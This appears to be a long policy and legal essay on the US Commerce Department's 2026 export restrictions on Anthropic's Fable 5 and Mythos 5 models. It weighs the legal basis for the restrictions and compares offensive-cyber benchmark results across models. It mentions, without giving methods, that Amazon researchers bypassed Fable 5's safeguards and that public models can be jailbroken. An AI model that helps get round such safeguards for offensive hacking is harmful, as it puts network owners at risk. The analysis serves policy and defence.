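In all three of his June letters, Lutnick assumed that a foreigner who uses Fable 5 or Mythos 5 over the internet receives an export. It is unclear whether American law supports this, because Anthropic kept the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model, on its servers. Foreign users sent prompts and received answers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crossed the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

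### Statute, regulations and licences

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department control civilian items that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover physical goods, software and "technology". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The blueprint of a machine tool is technology, and so is an engineer's spoken explanation of how to build one.

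Exporting an item means sending or taking it out of the United States. The rules also cover sending it from one foreign country to another (re-export) and passing it to someone else within the same foreign country (in-country transfer).

Many exports need no licence. An exporter looks up the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) on a control list and checks whether items with that number need a licence for the destination. An item the list does not restrict may still need a licence because of who will use it or for what. If a licence is needed, the exporter applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Just Security notes that neither Anthropic model was under any such restriction before 12 June.

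A deemed export can happen without anything crossing a border. The EAR treats the release of technology or source code to a "foreign person" as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a chip company in Texas that shows controlled designs to a German employee counts as exporting them to Germany. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so the rule covers a German on a temporary work visa but not one with a green card. Anthropic publicly described a ban on "any foreign national", which is slightly broader than the legal term "foreign person" used in the letter.

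### A licence requirement sent by letter

BIS can create a new control by publishing a rule and inviting comments. It can also privately notify one company that certain transactions now need a licence. This notice, which export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once and binds only the company that receives it. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security, and public restrictions have often followed.

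Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Mayer Brown both classify the June directive as an "is informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, discussed it in those terms at a House hearing, S&P Global (2026) reported in July. Lutnick's letter applied to everyone who was not American or a permanent resident, whereas earlier letters had named specific customers.

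One of the two legal grounds he cited is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used by, or diverted to, the military intelligence services of certain countries. Those countries include China, Russia and Venezuela, but not Germany. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive capabilities provide a factual basis for finding such a risk, but knows of no precedent for using this ground to control every foreign person regardless of country.

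A defender of the letter could answer that the regulation also covers diversion. A Chinese agency could open an account through a front company in Germany, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check who its users were. This risk would justify strict checks on customers, but it is a weaker reason to require a licence for the German government or for a known employee at a bank that Anthropic had already vetted.

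The other ground is section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The same section sets out a process of interagency consultation and public notice. The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked whether he had followed that process before he treated the models as an emerging technology, and if not, what allowed him to skip it. Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that licence applications get. That may be right for a letter under section 744.22, but it does not answer the members' question about section 4817, which has its own procedure.

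### Four candidates for the thing exported

Both grounds allow BIS to control exports, but neither expands what counts as an export. Lawyers have suggested four things Anthropic might be exporting when a foreigner uses its model: the weights, the model as "technology", the service of running it, and the answers.

Much depends on the choice, as three users show when they type the same prompt into Fable 5, which runs on a server in the United States. The first is a German engineer in Berlin, the second is the same engineer after she has moved to California on a work visa, and the third is an American in Berlin.

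| If the thing exported is | German in Berlin | German in California | American in Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| the weights | no export | no export, unless her job gives her the weights themselves | no export |
| the model, as technology that use "releases" | export | deemed export | export |
| the service of running the model | no export under BIS's past guidance | no export under BIS's past guidance | no export under BIS's past guidance |
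| the answer | export, if the answer contains controlled technology | deemed export, on the same condition | export, on the same condition |

The letter's wording covers all three. Most reports described the order as a ban on foreigners, but it named every destination as well as every foreign person, so it covers even the American in Berlin. If using a model remotely is not an export, however, the broad wording makes no difference to any of them.

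**Weights** fit the law best. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself", since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. A control on weights would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive them, but it would affect foreign staff at Anthropic, including some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government. Rozenshtein thinks that over time it would also make hiring abroad much harder for American AI companies.

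**The model as technology.** Lutnick's letter named the two models themselves, so he seems to have been treating them as controlled technology. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never done this with an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code. The EAR's definition of technology also requires that the information be needed for some other item, and Lutnick did not say which. The definition includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and was not written with AI in mind.

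What Anthropic sells is most plainly described as a service, and BIS has long said that selling computing over the internet is not an export. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

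**The model's answer** does leave the server and reach the user. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer may be "technology" if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Each answer would then need to be judged separately. A contract summary sent to the American in Berlin would not be a controlled export, but if she gets working attack code, Anthropic may have made an export. Her citizenship does not matter, because the code has gone to Germany.

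### What deemed exports would mean for employers

The government's reading has odd results inside American companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned clients that checking who logs in to the model would not be enough. Many companies connect a model to other software through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. A bank's code-review tool, for example, might use Fable 5 to check every change to the bank's software. If an Indian programmer on a work visa submits a change, the tool sends it to the model and shows her the reply. This could be a deemed export to India on the government's reading, even if she has never opened Fable 5 and does not know that the tool uses it.

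Some of these tools adopt the newest model automatically, so a company could have started using Fable 5 on 9 June without anyone deciding to. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every connection to the model, including those made by autonomous agents, and to find out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could reach it. The firm also advised them to confirm that outside suppliers were no longer sending requests to the model.

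Employers that handle controlled blueprints already limit access by immigration status, but they can keep the blueprints in a restricted folder. A general-purpose model may be built into the email, the coding tools and the customer database, so an employer would have to sort its staff by immigration status for much of their ordinary work, or do without the model.

### Whether the power covers remote use

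In setting out the case for the government, Loveless (2026) argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. On this view, if officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber skills, the cautious course was to stop the release first and assess the technical merits later. It would also be strange if the law stopped a foreign agency from buying a program but let it rent the same program.

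Distillation gives the government a more technical argument. If a user can reproduce much of what a model can do by asking it enough questions, giving that user access may amount to slowly transferring the model itself. Anthropic would find this awkward to dispute, since it has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have copied its models' abilities this way.

The main difficulty is the meaning of "release". When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it reveals nothing. Harvard Law Review applies this to Fable 5. A user sees an answer on a screen but not the weights, design or source code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has revealed the technology to her.

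The essay answers the distillation argument with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into object code, which computers can run. With much effort, a skilled person can reconstruct something like the source code from the object code. The EAR nevertheless excludes object code from its definition of a deemed export. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a release, it should not make access to a model one either. This is persuasive for the engineer in California but helps less in Berlin, because sending object code abroad is still an export of software, and a court would have to decide whether sending a stream of answers abroad is similar.

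The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS control remote access to items under the EAR. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power, though legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already has. WilmerHale reports that BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the bill, which is stronger evidence because it suggests the agency thought it needed the change.

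Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was exempt, because the EAR exempts widely disseminated software and anyone could buy access to the model. This defence works only if buying access counts as receiving the software, which the government would also have to argue to call it an export. The defence would be much harder to use for Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted organisations.

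Other laws would not have helped Lutnick much. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act can reach services, since the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, which are based on it, already cover some cloud services. But the Act forbids controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. It also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he was writing on 15 June, before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter. His best argument was that some of the model's answers might be controlled technology. The letter did not mention answers, and a ban on all use by all foreigners is a crude way to control the few that would qualify. The ban could be defended as a precaution if Anthropic's safeguards did not work, which was the fact in dispute. For ordinary use of Fable 5, the regulations and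 BIS's past guidance favour Anthropic.

No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. It argued that the directive went beyond what the statute allows and restricted informational materials. It dropped the case days after Lutnick withdrew the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

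Lutnick did not concede the point either. In his public statement on the withdrawal, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he said a licence was "no longer required" for exports of the models, including deemed exports. That wording leaves the government free to make the same claim about future models.

### An unpublished letter as precedent

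A letter to Anthropic does not bind Google or OpenAI, but they have good reason to take it seriously. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew that BIS could restrict a model's distribution if they did not take the voluntary route in Trump's June executive order. AI companies therefore have to plan for this power even though no published rule defines its limits.

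In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) objects that such decisions can accumulate until they work like a rule that no one drafted or opened to public comment. He thinks the most important unsettled question is the test for controlling a model. Officials could ask whether a model adds materially to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, or they could act whenever a model has a dangerous capability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's evidence that small, cheap models could match Fable 5's output would have been close to a complete defence under the first test and irrelevant under the second. Kessler said that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", which is compatible with either test.

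Members of both parties in Congress made this complaint. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, said that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, was among those who asked whether BIS would do better to write rules in advance than to spend more on enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", but he expected the government to develop further rules on releasing frontier models.

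Officials have good reasons to use letters. Public rulemaking takes months, while a model can reach millions of people in a day, and a published explanation might help attackers find a bypass. These reasons justify a temporary order much better than they justify leaving the standard unpublished after the emergency. As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical thresholds that concern it under ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list for items it has not yet permanently classified. Every developer would then know whether its model was near those thresholds.

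### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States had already written a general control on AI models that was narrower than Lutnick's letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS would normally have refused a licence to export such weights. Open-weight models were exempt, because weights cannot be recalled once anyone can download them.

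The rule made a large exception for allies. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* explains that companies headquartered in certain allied and partner countries could receive the weights without an individual licence if any ultimate parent company was also based in one of them. The rule also warned American cloud providers to be wary when certain foreign customers wanted to train a model large enough to fall under ECCN 4E091.

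The Diffusion Rule would not have stopped the three engineers from using Fable 5, because they would not have received the model's weights. It would have mattered if Anthropic had wanted to install a copy of the model in a foreign data centre. The June directive restricted far more people and made no exception for allies, although it came from an administration that had dismissed the rule as a burden on American innovation.

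The rule's main requirements never took effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Kessler told enforcement staff to ignore it. A formal rescission needed a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) noted that this was still to come, and it took eighteen months. Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both treat the rule as already rescinded in June 2026, although it had not yet been formally rescinded. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the regulations still contained a control on model weights that his department had chosen not to enforce.

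BIS formally removed the control on model weights in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule deleted ECCN 4E091 and a related provision that had extended the control to certain models made abroad, according to National Law Review (2026). It did not replace them with another control on weights.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The new rule deals with a different kind of remote access. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they appeared free to rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives certain customers too much computing power. Those customers are companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo,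 such as China.

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022. BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading one customer's work over several buildings. Foreign data centres that already exceeded it have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement can also apply to chips already abroad if their owner later starts renting them to such customers.

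The November rule does not require a licence to use AI models. The engineer in Berlin needs no permission under it to put a question to Fable 5, and Anthropic needs none to answer her. The rule can still affect the AI business indirectly. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that it also applies where a customer uses the computing power to train or supply models for Chinese companies. Even then, the licence concerns the chips in the data centre, not the prompts sent to a model.

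BIS has nevertheless moved away from its old position that computing over the internet is outside export law. According to WilmerHale, BIS appears to claim more power under ECRA in the rule than it had claimed before, and Congress has not passed the bill that BIS once supported to expand its power. BIS even maintains that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts that this reading will surprise many of the companies involved. A government lawyer defending another letter like Lutnick's could cite all this as evidence that BIS now believes it has authority over remote access.

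The comparison would help only partly. BIS can attach conditions to the physical shipment of an advanced chip to a Malaysian data centre, but Fable 5 answered the engineer in Berlin from a server in the United States, without anyone shipping her anything.

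## The case for restricting foreign access

Whether Lutnick had the power to cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is one question, and whether he had good reason to is another. Officials gave their reasons in fragments: a post by David Sacks, remarks by people who would not be named, and a few sentences in Lutnick's letters. With help from analysts who take the danger seriously, the fragments add up to an argument with five premises:

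1. The model gives attackers help that they cannot get elsewhere.
2. Foreign access is an important route by which adversaries obtain that help.
3. A ban closes the route.
4. The government and the operators of critical systems use the time gained to harden those systems.
5. The gain exceeds the loss to defenders in allied countries.

Anthropic supplied some of the best support for the first premise. On the day the ban ended, it wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model and "all but the most skilled human security experts". Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks observed that the company had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. If Anthropic was right, it is hard to see why anyone in the world should be able to buy the same model behind a safeguard that Amazon's researchers got round within days. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*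 was willing to accept that the model is better at attacking software and that Anthropic had been right to release it cautiously. It added that users can jailbreak the guardrails of any public model.

The case for acting early is that officials can lift a ban on a harmless model by letter, as Lutnick did, but cannot take back what attackers have learned from a dangerous model left on sale. Hoefer, who does not take the government's side, thinks critics underrate this point, because "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". He also sees a practical advantage in a broad rule, because officials would need current knowledge of every comparable model in the world to judge whether a model adds anything to what adversaries already have, and he doubts that the agencies have it.

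The official who spoke to Axios on the first day wanted to use the time gained to harden the government's national security systems. Some people in the security industry liked the arrangement that followed on 26 June. Mike Britton, chief information officer of the security company Abnormal AI, told ITPro that giving Mythos to a vetted set of American organisations was "actually the right model". But his argument supports vetting, which Anthropic can do for a German bank as well as an American one.

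Only the fifth premise depends on how much allied defenders lose without the model. There is evidence on each of the first four.

### Whether Mythos gives attackers something new

The most useful independent test is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that UK AISI built with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps in order, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

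No model had finished the course before April 2026. The AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. On shorter expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

For about three weeks, Anthropic's model was the only one to have finished the course. On 30 April the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a public product, had finished in two attempts out of ten and had beaten Mythos Preview on a range of the shorter exercises, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The institute later gave GPT-5.5's score as three. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the two models as roughly level. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber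 capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which the institute received later, finished six times out of ten and completed a second course, modelled on industrial control systems, that no earlier model had completed.

These networks are easier to attack than most real ones because nobody defends them and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access to them, but could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

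The results support the premise for Mythos 5, which is at least about as strong as Mythos Preview, but the margin over rival models was narrow and changed every few weeks. A defender of the ban can fairly reply that GPT-5.5, as a public product, has safeguards that stop attackers from freely using its full capabilities. But Fable 5 had safeguards too, and Anthropic says they were the strongest it had ever applied. The defender would have to explain why those were inadequate if OpenAI's are good enough.

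The disputed Amazon bypass does not provide that explanation. Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report, but this finding concerns the bypass, not Mythos 5. Mythos 5 could be uniquely dangerous even if the bypass exposed none of the danger. For Fable 5, the premise holds only if some bypass gives users the skills of Mythos, and Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal bypass. The argument for a ban is therefore strong for Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use, but weak for Fable 5, which anybody could buy.

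### How an adversary would get the model

An adversary could gain access to a frontier model by becoming a customer, directly or under a false name. It could also steal the model or train a copy on the model's answers. A ban on foreign customers works better against some of these methods than others.

Anthropic already refused to serve users inside China, as Albergotti notes. A Chinese intelligence service that wanted Fable 5 in early June would have had to open an account in another country or through a front company. The ban stopped this only because Anthropic shut the model down for everybody. Had it kept serving people who claimed to be American, a false American identity would have worked as well as one from another country. The 26 June list had a similar weakness for Mythos 5, since someone who broke into a listed organisation might have reached the model from there.

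Two cases of access are known to have worried officials in Washington, and a general ban was not the remedy for either. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that one of the companies, SK Telecom, lost its access at the White House's request days before the ban began. Officials were worried about its business interests, and The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* reports that its parent group also held a stake in China Unicom, a Chinese state carrier, until 2009. Such ties justify scrutiny of a customer, but they are not evidence that anything reached China. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reports that all three of South Korea's large carriers denied a connection with the ban.

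In April, a group used information from a data breach to get into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. Its members were not Anthropic's customers, so a rule about whom Anthropic may supply would not have stopped them.

Theft of the weights would be worse, because the thief would have a permanent copy of Mythos 5 with no classifiers and no one monitoring its use. The export ban did nothing to prevent this, since it controlled only licensed access and the weights stayed on the same servers throughout June. A government that feared theft would do better to set security standards for those servers. The possibility of theft also makes a customer ban less effective against the most capable adversaries, because a state that can steal the weights has little need for an account.

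A ban on foreign access should help most against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This takes a very large number of answers, and someone has to pose as a customer to collect them. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's technology for its model Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at writing exploits than in other fields. One plausible reason is that a copy learns only from the answers it is trained on, and Fable 5's classifiers block most answers about attacking software.

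This is only partly reassuring, because UK AISI thinks that hacking skill often emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and independent work. A company that copies a model's general ability may therefore gain some of its hacking skill later without seeing an exploit. A ban on foreign access would slow such copying if it lasted months. In two and a half weeks, it could have interrupted a copying campaign but probably not ended one.

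### How long the lead lasts

An adversary who cannot use an American model can wait for a comparable one from elsewhere. Chinese companies publish many of their best models with open weights, which means anyone can download and run them. The gap between these models and the closed American ones is therefore a rough guide to how long the adversary would have to wait.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the gap between open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months. For each open-weight model, the institute looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from another Chinese company, was five months behind. On The Last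 Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

Officials could have known roughly this when they imposed the ban. Eight days earlier, on 4 June, Andrew Strait of UK AISI had said that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

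The institute states most of the estimate's limits. The estimate rests on two models, and the institute made no special effort to get the best out of them, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has so few networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than a Claude model released seven months earlier, which was not at the frontier even then. Most importantly, GLM-5.2 matched models from before Mythos Preview, and the institute warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

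The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave a longer estimate, finding that DeepSeek V4 trails the US frontier by eight months, but that figure measures general ability and not cyber skill alone (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

Attackers confined to last winter's models would be noticeably worse at their work, which supports the case for a ban. In February UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take, had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that pace holds, a model that is *m* months behind can handle tasks 2^(−*m*/4.7) times as long as the best models can. That is a little over half the length at four months behind and just over a third at seven. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then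 beat the trend, so the real difference may have been larger in June.

However, Mythos Preview was already two months old on 12 June. If the 4-to-7-month gap held, an open-weight model of the same strength would appear between early August and early November 2026. Even a permanent ban would then have delayed an adversary's access to this level of skill by only about two to five months. The delay would be shorter for a state with better models than the ones Chinese companies publish.

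That forecast can be checked against later tests. UK AISI and CAISI jointly examined Kimi K3 in July, as described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports results for it from Anthropic and the security testing firm Irregular.

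| Chinese model | Test | Its result | American comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 for the strongest models | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | exploits giving full control, for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 0 | 20 on average for the strongest models | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's test of working attacks | 12% of attempts | 14% for Mythos | The Straits Times |
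| GLM-5.3 | Irregular's multi-stage attacks | 3 of 13 scenarios | 9 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra, on a different set | The Straits Times |

Kimi K3 also finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview first did so. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is of what the models can do rather than what customers can get from them. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap mainly to reliability over long operations and less to basic security knowledge. Unreliability may matter little to an attacker who can run the model repeatedly, provided that failed attempts do not alert the target.

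GLM-5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview and nearly equalled a Mythos model in Anthropic's own test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, also put it about four months behind leading American systems. The test result suggests that the institute's shorter estimate was about right, at least for some tasks. But some of GLM-5.3's skill may come from remembering code it saw in training. When Irregular tested its ability to find flaws in open-source code, such memory played a part in about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. A model that relies on memory will do worse on a bank's private software, which it has never seen.

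The Israeli company A Security avoided that problem by building new web applications and planting 14 flaws in each. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run and that GLM-5.3 was the only model to find each flaw at least once in three runs. Both equalled or beat the Google, OpenAI and xAI models tested. The test did not include an Anthropic model, and finding flaws planted in a web application is easier than taking control of Chrome, but the results suggest that open-weight models are no longer far behind on easier tasks.

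Chinese companies and their admirers had claimed parity much sooner. In the last week of June, Keven Knight, head of the security firm Talion, told ITPro that China's 360 Security Technology had just launched a platform that "mirrors Mythos". Mallett (2026), in *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*, made a similar claim. The Wall Street Journal reported more cautiously that, according to researchers, GLM-5.2 was on a par with Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios but still behind in other areas. This account comes from *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), whose headline omits the qualification. The security company Semgrep said that GLM-5.2 had also beaten Claude Opus 4.8 in some tests.

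These claims are compatible with UK AISI's less flattering result. Finding a flaw is easier than turning it into a working attack, and Mythos Preview's biggest advance was in building attacks. A product can be comparable to Mythos at finding flaws and still be months behind at exploiting them. The June headlines therefore did not prove that the ban was already pointless, although its critics had a good case that it soon would be.

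When open-weight models catch up, attackers will find them easier to use than the American ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits, and that people who run such a model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. The open-weight models are also cheaper. UK AISI estimated that one attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

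### Whether delay is worth having

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restrictions on valuable technology "will not fully prevent" its spread, and that holding back a finished model does not slow the development of the next one. It also rejects the idea that shutting out foreigners makes America safer, arguing that restricting access for foreign safety institutes and allies weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a crisis such as a global financial crash.

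The claim about spread is true, but it does not defeat the case for a ban. No export control is fully effective, and a government can reasonably want attackers to get a tool in November instead of June. Even if nobody uses the delay, it means some months with fewer attacks, and it is worth much more if defenders repair their systems in the meantime. UK AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time" for defenders who have the closed ones.

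That last condition is a problem for the June directive. UK AISI's preparation time is a period in which defenders have the better model and attackers do not. From 12 to 26 June, neither side had Mythos 5. Many Glasswing members may still have had Mythos Preview and so kept part of their advantage, but the ban reduced the head start it was supposed to protect.

A longer ban would have other drawbacks. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), the analyst Martin Chorzempa said that export controls always encourage alternative suppliers, as China's restrictions on rare earths led other countries to consider opening their own mines. If foreign customers who lose American models pay Chinese companies instead, those companies will have more money for their next model and may catch up sooner. The effect would be slow, since three weeks of extra revenue would not fund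 a frontier model. This is therefore a stronger argument against a permanent ban, or repeated short ones that customers come to expect, than against a single emergency order.

### What the government did with eighteen days

The official who wanted the models locked down until the government had hardened its systems set a condition that the government could meet or fail to meet. The need was real, since agencies across the federal government were asking for Mythos in April, according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026).

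In eighteen days, an agency can install overdue patches, tighten the rules on who may log in, and start keeping proper records of activity on its network. UK AISI recommends these measures against models like Mythos because it has shown that such models can break into poorly defended systems. An agency cannot replace old equipment or rewrite unmaintained software in that time.

Lutnick did not claim that any of this had happened when he withdrew the controls. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes his letter, which gives only Anthropic's three promises as grounds. His public post mentioned only the review of Fable 5. The new classifier and the promises may well improve security, but they change Anthropic's models and conduct, not the government's own networks.

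Agencies may have done more than they announced, since they have good reason not to reveal which of their systems were weak. But if hardening was the condition for ending the ban, Lutnick could have said that agencies had met it without naming any systems, and he gave a different reason instead. Either the official who spoke to Axios on the first day was not describing the administration's settled policy, or the policy changed within three weeks.

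### Evidence that a ban bought useful time

Officials could test much of the argument with existing records. According to Anthropic's statement of 12 June, the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so on the night of the ban its records should have gone back to the launch three days earlier. They could show whether people connected with hostile states were using the model, what they asked it to do, and whether it did it. If the records show no such users, the ban may still have deterred some from signing up, but there would be little evidence that foreign customers were an important route for hostile states.

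Intelligence agencies might know what those users did after 12 June. If they switched to GLM-5.2 and carried on as before, the ban delayed them by a few days at most. It had a larger effect if they abandoned an operation or took months longer over it. Testers could study the delay without any spying. Each month, they could give the best open-weight model flaws that Mythos 5 had turned into working attacks, and record when it first succeeded. This would be better than inferring the delay from release dates and average scores, because it would measure the delay for the attacks that matter.

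To measure the hardening, the government would need to count the serious known flaws in its systems on 12 June and again on 30 June, and compare the change with an ordinary month. Agencies install patches all the time, so a ban can be credited only with repairs beyond the usual number that were finished before attackers had a model good enough to exploit the flaws. An inspector general could check both counts and publish the totals without identifying any vulnerable machine.

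## The case for giving defenders access wherever they are

An export ban on an AI model is worth having only if it hinders attackers more than defenders. Two days after the June directive, a group of security professionals told Lutnick that his order hindered defenders more. Most of them focused on American security, but other critics of the order argued that defenders in any country should have the best models and that access should not depend on a user's nationality.

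### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the open letter "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", addressed to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. It had more than 40 signatures on the evening of Sunday 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that at 126 names, the list had at least 26 current or former security chiefs and 21 chief executives. The signatories included Joe Levy, head of the security company Sophos, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency.

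The signatories asked the government to lift the controls on both models and adopt an open, scientific process for judging AI risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. They accepted that some restrictions might be needed, but only "to the minimal extent necessary to ensure the safety of the American public".

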